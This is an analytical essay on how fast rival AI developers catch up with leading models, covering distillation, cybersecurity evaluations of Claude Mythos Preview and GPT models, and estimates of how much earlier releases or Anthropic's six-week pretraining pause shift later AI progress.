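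Lambert's position on how much distillation matters is unclear. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, he wrote that a large part of the catching up was probably due to constant distillation, though this mattered less as reinforcement learning grew. In his reply to Anthropic the same month, he wrote that he would not call distillation a crucial factor and that its effect on the lag would be hard to measure. Both could be true if distillation used to matter more than it does now. He also suggests that distillation is partly a way around the chip shortage. A company that has money but can't buy enough chips can pay to generate training data with a rival's model, which runs on the rival's chips.

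### What a steady lag implies

A steady lag does not prove that the followers depend on the leaders, although dependence could produce one. If Moonshot needed six months to copy whatever Anthropic released, it would always be six months behind, however fast Anthropic went.

But an independent developer with a fixed shortage of computing power would also stay a fixed distance behind. Suppose the leader's effective computing power (the number of operations it can afford, adjusted for better methods) grows by a factor g each year, and the follower always has 1/h as much. The follower has today what the leader had T years ago, where

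T = log h ÷ log g.

In a made-up example where the follower has a ten-fold handicap and growth is ten-fold per year, the lag is always 12 months, even if the follower never looks at the leader's models. If distillation cuts the handicap three-fold, to 3.3, the lag falls to about 6 months and stays there. The other 6 months are the follower's spillover. Someone who saw only the steady 6-month lag could not tell whether the follower had this help or started with a 3.3-fold handicap and had none.

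Epoch AI's weak guess is that the gap in ability has not changed much because the overall gap in computing power hasn't either. It expects American spending on data centres and limits on chip exports to China to widen the computing gap over the next few years, which would test this explanation. A growing Chinese lag would show that computing power matters, while an unchanged lag despite a doubled chip gap would make copying the likelier explanation. Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, has already suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

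Another test is how the lag changed when the leaders sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. If followers copy each model in a fixed time, their lag in months would stay the same and they would fall further behind in points. If they instead have a fixed handicap but gain from the same better methods as everyone else, they would stay the same number of points behind, and their lag in months would fall by nearly half.

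The record so far is ambiguous. Chinese models were 14 months behind when they first passed GPT-4 in May 2024 and have mostly been much closer since, which fits a fixed handicap. But the 14-month lag is a single case, and GPT-4 was an unusually big step. Epoch AI's average lags for open-weight models have not fallen. The faster pace also came largely from reasoning models, which the followers may have built sooner because OpenAI had shown that they worked, and a developer can benefit a lot from its rivals' ideas in this way even if it doesn't use their models' outputs.

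A model can outdo the model it learned from, so Kimi K3's first place in a coding contest is only limited evidence that Moonshot was not just copying. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it so well from unreleased versions of Opus.

The most direct test of whether followers depend on closed developers' releases would be for those developers to keep their new models private for a year. Dependent followers would approach the level of the last public model and then slow down, while independent ones would pass it at their usual speed.

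Something a little like this happened in the summer and autumn of 2026. She Zongming writes that after Anthropic and others strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese companies released no major flagship for about two months, and many people took this as proof that the companies had depended on distillation. Moonshot then launched K3.1 Pro, and She Zongming calls the launch the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation.

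It is a counterexample to little more than the strongest version of the claim. Two months is an ordinary interval between flagship models, so the silence was weak evidence to begin with. Nobody outside the companies knows how well the defences worked. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot could have collected any outputs it needed for the base before the defences were in place, and reinforcement learning is the part of training that needs such outputs least.

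A model that Moonshot trained from scratch after losing access to Claude would be a better test, particularly in coding and tool use, where Anthropic says the copying was concentrated. If Moonshot had relied on Claude, it should fall behind in those skills first. Its lag in mathematics should stay about the same, because a program can check the answers.

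## Claude Mythos Preview: matching a model that few outsiders could use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from nearly everyone because it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations had access a month later. Even within the American government, the National Security Agency could use the model but CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, could not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

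OpenAI's rivals could use GPT-4 or o1 as ordinary customers, but most of Anthropic's rivals could not use Mythos Preview. They knew such a model was possible and roughly how well it did on tests, but they had no outputs to train on. This makes the case a rough natural experiment on distillation. If rivals caught up as fast as usual, they probably didn't need the outputs, and if they took much longer, the outputs may matter a lot. The evidence is weaker because anyone could still learn from Anthropic's older public models, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

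### OpenAI's match after 16 days

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models from different companies through the same cybersecurity tests, so its results can show when one company's model matched another's. Some of the tests are short tasks that each need one or two skills. Others are "ranges", simulated company networks that a model must take over in many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

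Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published six days later, found that the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level short tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

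OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and a week later AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had also completed the range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for a second range, "Cooling Tower".

| AISI's report | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | not completed |
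| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | no result given |
| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | no completion reported |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 therefore matched the first version of Mythos Preview, and the lag from announcement to release was 16 days. The difference between two completions and three means very little, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will manage two or fewer in ten attempts about 38% of the time. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of the short tasks.

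It is less clear that GPT-5.5 matched the newer version. Two equally good models would differ by three or more completions on The Last Ones about a quarter of the time, so that result alone isn't conclusive. However, only Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower. AISI's short tasks can't show whether the models are equally good, because both were close to perfect on the longest ones. On the cybersecurity version of the ECI that Epoch AI described in October, Mythos Preview scores 165 and GPT-5.5 scores 162.

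By this stricter standard, OpenAI took months. Its next stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was only slightly better than GPT-5.5 at attacking systems, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so it is unclear whether it reached Mythos Preview's level. GPT-6 Astra, which scores 171 on Epoch AI's index, clearly passed it. OpenAI was still describing Astra as an upcoming model in August, so if GPT-5.6 Sol fell short, the lag was about four months or more.

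When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cybersecurity abilities. The lag was 16 days, so even the low end of that range was more than ten times too long. Anthropic knew its own model better than anyone and had an interest in correctly estimating how long defenders had to prepare, but it didn't know what OpenAI was about to release.

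### Was GPT-5.5 already in training?

OpenAI almost certainly had GPT-5.5 under way before Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, because a model of this size takes months to train. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the launch and put the model through its full set of safety tests. It could hardly have done all that in the 16 days after the announcement even if the model had already been finished, let alone if it was still being trained. OpenAI might have heard rumours of Mythos Preview earlier, but only rumours that arrived months before the announcement could have affected the main training run.

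This makes GPT-5.5 one of the best examples of independent progress in the cases so far. The spillover from Mythos Preview to its abilities must be close to zero, but OpenAI may have hurried the launch because a competitor was getting all the attention. If GPT-5.5 launched a month early, the pull-forward from Mythos Preview is about a month and a half. If it launched on schedule, the pull-forward is just the 16 days.

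These figures use public dates, and Anthropic was further ahead internally if it held its finished model back for longer than OpenAI did.

Restricted access also makes the public dates harder to interpret. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 from late April, though with strict limits on its cybersecurity abilities, and OpenAI gave vetted defenders versions with fewer limits. So OpenAI released a model of roughly this ability to the general public before Anthropic did. For companies that weren't Anthropic's partners, the announcement of Mythos Preview only brought forward the knowledge that such models existed.

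In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models could complete, measured in human working time, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. The two companies made these unusually large jumps within weeks of each other, too soon for either to have copied the other's finished model. This suggests that they were acting on the same ideas or had both just gained access to much more computing power. Some of those ideas may have come from earlier releases. Mythos Preview contributed little or nothing to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI could have learned from older Claude models, and Anthropic from older GPT models.

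The stricter standard supports a weaker conclusion because four months is long enough for OpenAI to have reacted to Mythos Preview, perhaps by training its next model harder on cybersecurity. Although GPT-5.5's success can't be due to spillover, GPT-6 Astra's could partly reflect it.

### The harder test in December

By the end of the year, The Last Ones was so easy for the best models that it no longer separated them. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger defences than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path planted for the models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports the outcome for three OpenAI models, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

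| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is striking. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected models to take much longer to beat the range.

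OpenAI had seen signs of this jump in August, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in its rating system for dangerous abilities. That level is higher than the "High" it had given earlier models. A Critical model can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. AISI agrees that both Astra models meet that standard.

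These results show how fast one company's models improved, but we can't calculate a catch-up lag from them yet because AISI hasn't tested other developers' models on Zero Energy. Anthropic may already have had a model that could do it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, though Epoch AI warns that some of its scores come from only a few tests. If that tie is accurate, the two companies were as close then as they had been in April.

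### Open-weight models and cybersecurity

The gap between these companies and open-weight developers was wider. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the two groups on Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Month of release or announcement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model | – | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
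| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | – | 171 |

Open-weight models may be no further behind in cybersecurity than in other fields, even though Barry's lag of six to seven months is longer than some estimates of the general open-weight lag. Epoch AI put the general lag at four months for early 2026, and Raschka put it at three for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Epoch AI's figure depends on its generous rule for what counts as a match. Comparing scores directly, which is closer to what Barry did, gives a general lag of about six months. Barry also seems to have counted back from October, which adds however long GLM-5.3 had already been out.

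UK AISI measured a slightly shorter cybersecurity lag in July, but the lag varied too much by task to be described by one number. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

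AISI cautioned that its July figures do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. After a jump like that, the lag grows by a month every month until a follower reaches the new level. GLM-5.2 had been compared only with models from before the jump. GLM-5.3, in October, was just below the jump, so the lag could appear to have grown even if Z.ai was improving at its usual speed.

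Open-weight models provide a second, weaker test of whether restricting access slows imitation. Six months after April, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was two points short of GPT-5.5, which Z.ai could have queried, and five points short of Mythos Preview, which it probably couldn't. If open-weight models soon pass GPT-5.5 but take another year to pass Mythos Preview, the restriction might be the reason. But Mythos Preview also scored higher than GPT-5.5, and Z.ai could by then have learned from newer Claude models. And once GPT-5.5 came out, people outside Anthropic's partners could query a model of roughly the same ability as Mythos Preview.

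A developer can also fall behind on purpose. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, and accepted a lower score on a hacking test, according to The Next Web. This did not affect Barry's figure, because Kimi K3.1 Pro launched after he had published it. But anyone who uses that model to measure the cybersecurity lag will overestimate how long Moonshot needed to catch up, since Moonshot chose to create part of the gap. If other open-weight developers do the same, the cybersecurity lag will grow even though they are no less able to close it.

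### Two separate findings in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies made their discoveries while testing unreleased models, which makes this the closest thing to a case with no public model to copy. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

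Neither company could have trained on the outputs of the other's unreleased model without a serious leak. If the word "separately" is accurate, both companies became able to make this kind of discovery at about the same time, which suggests that their internal models were closely matched. If either company had not existed, the other would probably still have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

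Outsiders don't know how much later it would have done so, because the companies haven't published the dates of their findings. They say only that they made them "in recent months" and that they are deliberately withholding the exact timelines. The findings could be a few days or a few months apart, and outsiders don't know which company was first. The companies also don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. If one found a minor flaw and the other a serious one, they were less closely matched than the joint statement suggests.

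The second discovery may not have been completely independent either. A weakness is easier to find when you know one exists, and the second company would have needed only a hint from staff or officials to know that the search was worth the effort, though there is no evidence that it got one. Both companies also benefit from the impression that others would have made the discovery anyway, because it makes their research easier to defend. In the same statement, they argue that American companies are not the only ones doing such research and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

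Every other developer now knows from their announcement that such weaknesses exist, but the methods remain secret. If a third developer finds such weaknesses in the next few months, it may have been close already, or it may have started looking because of the announcement. It might also keep the discovery to itself, leaving no public date from which to measure the lag.

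## Whether an earlier system makes later systems arrive earlier

OpenAI may have brought models like GPT-3 forward by about 13 months, but that doesn't mean the AI systems of 2030 will also arrive 13 months early. A catch-up lag is evidence only about the system that rivals matched, while people who worry that AI is moving too fast mostly care about later, more capable systems.

The pass-through, k, is the share of a pull-forward that carries over to a later system. If a developer brings one system forward by A months, it brings the later system forward by k × A months. Suppose a system appears in January 2024 instead of January 2025, so that A is 12, and a much more capable system would otherwise have appeared in January 2030:

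| k | Shift in the later system | New date of the later system | Time between the two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | January 2030 | 6 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | July 2029 | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | January 2029 | 5 years |

Without the developer, the two systems would have been five years apart. If k is below 1, that interval grows by (1 − k) × A months. Some people care more about the length of the interval than about the final date. In the LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's effect, one participant argued that most safety research done before language models existed was a dead end, so the useful time for preparation began only when researchers had such models to study. On this view, GPT-3's early arrival did not reduce the useful time if k was 1, and increased it if k was lower.

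The pass-through can also be above 1 if an early system starts a race that would never have begun otherwise, or negative if the system alarms governments into slowing everyone down.

### Cheaper computing or new ideas

The LessWrong commenter who thought OpenAI had used up three to seven years described two deliberately simplified models of progress. In the compute-limited model, AGI arrives as soon as computing is cheap enough, and building a chatbot can't speed that up. An early GPT-3 changes the dates of the systems between it and AGI but not the date of AGI itself, so k is 0. The commenter thought OpenAI's work would be purely good in such a world, because it would give researchers models to study and warn the public without making AGI arrive sooner.

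In the insight-limited model, developers have to take a series of steps, roughly in order, and the price of computing is irrelevant. Some steps are ideas, such as the transformer or training with human feedback, and others are expensive experiments, such as scaling up GPT-2 into GPT-3. If somebody takes one step a year early, every later step also comes a year early, so k is 1.

The commenter called both models false, since developers can partly make up for worse methods with more computing power, but thought the insight-limited one was closer to reality. The commenter also guessed that language models arrive a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are impressive and useful enough to drive its development. This guess also implies that k is near 1.

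One can combine the two models by treating ability as the product of two factors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, multiplies training compute by the gains from better methods to get "effective compute". If better methods account for a share s of the growth in effective compute, then putting the whole field's methods A months ahead moves overall progress ahead by s × A months. If that head start lasts, k equals s.

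Cotra's figures imply a value for s. She estimates that for AI to improve twice as fast overall, methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Let c be the usual growth rate of training compute and m that of methods. Because effective compute is a product, the growth rates add. With c unchanged and methods improving three times as fast,

c + 3m = 2(c + m), so c = m and s = 1/2.

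Replacing 3 with 2.5 gives s = 2/3. An early discovery would therefore have a pass-through between 1/2 and 2/3, provided the field keeps its head start.

### A head start can shrink

The field may not keep the time it gains from an earlier system, because ideas get harder to find. AI companies have kept up their pace partly by hiring more researchers and buying more computing each year. A company that gets an idea early has to look for the next one with fewer researchers than it would have had later.

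Suppose that each new idea takes twice as much work as the one before, and that the number of researchers doubles every year, starting with 100 in 2024. The field then completes one idea a year. Now suppose that a developer gives everyone the first idea a year early:

| Idea | Work needed (researcher-years) | Usual date | Date with the head start | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | End of 2024 | End of 2023 | 12 |
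| Second | 200 | End of 2025 | Middle of 2025 | 6 |
| Third | 400 | End of 2026 | End of September 2026 | 3 |
| Fourth | 800 | End of 2027 | Mid-November 2027 | 1.5 |

The developer saved the field 100 researcher-years, which was a year's work for the field in 2024 but only six and a half weeks' work by 2027. k falls by half at every step, even though progress in this example depends entirely on ideas. For k to stay near 1, the early idea must also bring forward the growth in research effort, for instance by attracting money or by leading to a system that does some of the research.

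The cases so far suggest a mixture of the two models. Google had the means to build a system like GPT-3 but lacked the conviction to do it, which fits the insight-limited model. Rivals needed about as much computing to match GPT-4 as OpenAI had used, which fits the compute-limited model. The faster progress after o1 seems to have come from an idea, although spending was also rising.

An early idea probably speeds up later systems more than an early training run does. Once rivals know that a method works, they can use it in every later model. But a developer that pays for an unusually large training run before chips get cheaper may not be able to afford the next big increase in scale until prices fall.

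### Did Anthropic bring AI forward by months?

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a "playbook" of ways to reduce the risks from AI. One way was to have a successful, careful AI company. A critic replied in the comments that such a company puts pressure on its rivals to move faster, and gave Anthropic as an example.

The critic guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by three to five months. Most of this estimate came from the critic's belief that Anthropic had led OpenAI to release both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. The critic argued that Google had not been a serious competitor in those months, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer and waited before adding features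 such as plug-ins to GPT-4.

Three to five months seems high even for the effect on the products, since OpenAI's rush brought ChatGPT's launch forward by three and a half months at most and may have had nothing to do with Anthropic.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic put some pressure on its rivals but thought the effect was small with so many companies competing. He also thought it was a big leap to infer that if a product arrived some months early, transformative AI would arrive that much earlier too. The critic answered that the product's shift was, if anything, a lower bound on the shift in transformative AI, because an early release brings in money, demand for chips and talented people sooner, and because AI then speeds up AI research. The critic added that ChatGPT in particular had transformed the whole industry.

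Karnofsky disagreed, and asked what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but still released GPT-4 on the same date. Research would have continued in the meantime, because companies that were already active before ChatGPT did a disproportionate share of it and had enough money to go at nearly full speed for those few months. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable when it came out. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later, which matters to anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down.

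How much ChatGPT's release date mattered depends on what limits investment. Karnofsky described two possibilities. ChatGPT may have created so much excitement that money and people came in as fast as they could, in which case launching it three months earlier would have moved all the later investment three months earlier. Or investors may respond to what AI can visibly do, in which case GPT-4 would have drawn about the same investment when it was released, regardless of when ChatGPT launched. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

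Later revenue figures favour the second possibility. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. A burst of excitement in late 2022 is unlikely to make revenue growth speed up four years later, but better models could. Part of the increase in the growth rate, however, comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year.

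The critic's claim about a lower bound has a more basic problem, which Karnofsky also raised. He expected almost all of the events the critic listed to happen at some point before transformative AI. If an early release brings them all forward by three months, it's unclear why transformative AI should come forward by more than that. This holds even if AI speeds up AI research. If progress depends only on how good the current models are, and gets faster as they improve, then a world that reaches ChatGPT's level three months early follows the same curve three months ahead and reaches every later level three months early too. This kind of compounding gives a pass-through of 1, no matter how fast progress becomes.

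A pass-through above 1 requires the earlier system to cause something that would otherwise have happened much later or not at all. Oliver Habryka makes a claim of this kind when he argues that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft. So does the critic, who argues more broadly that one more serious competitor shows investors that competition is possible. The critic was also right to distrust the defence that others would have done the same anyway, since few companies were close to OpenAI in early 2023. That defence is stronger in 2026, when several companies can match a new model within months.

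Karnofsky's view had changed for a similar reason. In mid-2022 he had worried about the kind of acceleration the critic described. By 2023 ChatGPT was out, and he thought one more company could add much less to it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2023, the idea of AI speeding up AI research was mostly a prediction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides some direct evidence. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

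*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This is strong evidence that compute is not the only limit on progress. But the finding is about growth in training compute, and researchers also need chips to test their ideas and run the AI that helps them.

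The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR depends on AI companies for access, and that some have given it free use of their models, but that it takes no payment for its work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes a wishful reading of the data less likely.

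If AI doubles the overall pace, it must speed up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute).

Doubling output with the same computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten, because ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

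AI help of this kind raises the pass-through. In the example with four ideas, the head start shrank because the number of researchers grew on a fixed schedule, regardless of what anyone had discovered. Suppose instead that each new idea produces a better model, which doubles the amount of research people can do. The second idea then arrives a year after the first, whenever the first arrives, and the third arrives a year after the second. The head start stays at 12 months and k is 1. The real value is probably lower because experiments still need chips, and chip factories keep to a roughly fixed schedule.

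It's less obvious that AI help makes one company's lead grow. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rival, and each starts to progress twice as fast once its models reach a certain level. The leader gets there first, and the gap in ability grows for three months, until the rival reaches the same level and speeds up too. The leader is still three months ahead, but the gap in ability is now twice as large.

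The lag would grow if AI helped the rival less, perhaps because the rival had fewer chips to run it on. METR's figure is lower when other companies are included, which may be a sign of this or may only reflect which of their models METR could include. Public releases are a poor guide because a company can use a model in its own research long before selling it. Mowshowitz notes that one could see a single jump at Mythos Preview, and no other change of pace, in Anthropic's public models alone. The acceleration became clear only once METR added Anthropic's internal models.

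### Six weeks' delay and two or three days' difference

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that leading makes it easier to raise safety standards across the industry, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

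The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate how much the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the 42-day delay, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei compared the delay with the leads between companies, while Lifland estimated its effect on a much later date. A six-week delay might drop Anthropic out of first place and still make almost no difference to when anyone builds a dangerous system.

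It is tempting to take 5% to 7% as a general value for k. Paul Christiano's one to two weeks for the extra investment after ChatGPT imply a similar pass-through, roughly 7% to 13%. But the AI Futures Project's own results show how much the ratio depends on what a company delays. It also modelled a waiting period, in which a company may not use each new model for AI research until some time has passed:

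| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait has a much larger effect here than a six-week pause in pretraining, partly because the wait applies to every new model, while the pause happens once. The wait also delays the help that AI gives to researchers. During the pause, Anthropic's other research continues, so when the training run starts in January, it can use what the company's researchers have learned since November. The finished model may be less than six weeks late, or better than it would have been without the pause.

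For the same reason, the six-week delay can't be treated as a negative pull-forward. It is how much later one company starts a training run, not how much later the world gets a matching system. The estimate also seems to cover only the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work, which could slow it down further.

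GPT-3 also differs from a delayed training run in that OpenAI's rivals learned from it and could use what they learned in everything they built afterwards. If Anthropic starts a training run in November instead of January, its rivals learn nothing from it until they hear about the results. Applying 5% to 7% to the 13-month estimate for GPT-3 would give a shift of three to four weeks in later systems, but would omit most of GPT-3's effect on the rest of the field.

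The date matters too. In 2020 few companies were trying to build very large language models, and AI did little of the research. By late 2026 several companies were within months of one another, and AI was doing a large part of the research. The estimate of two to three days also relies on a model's assumptions about how much progress depends on computing, research labour and help from AI. Someone who made different assumptions, as the LessWrong commenter might, would calculate a different pass-through from the same six weeks.
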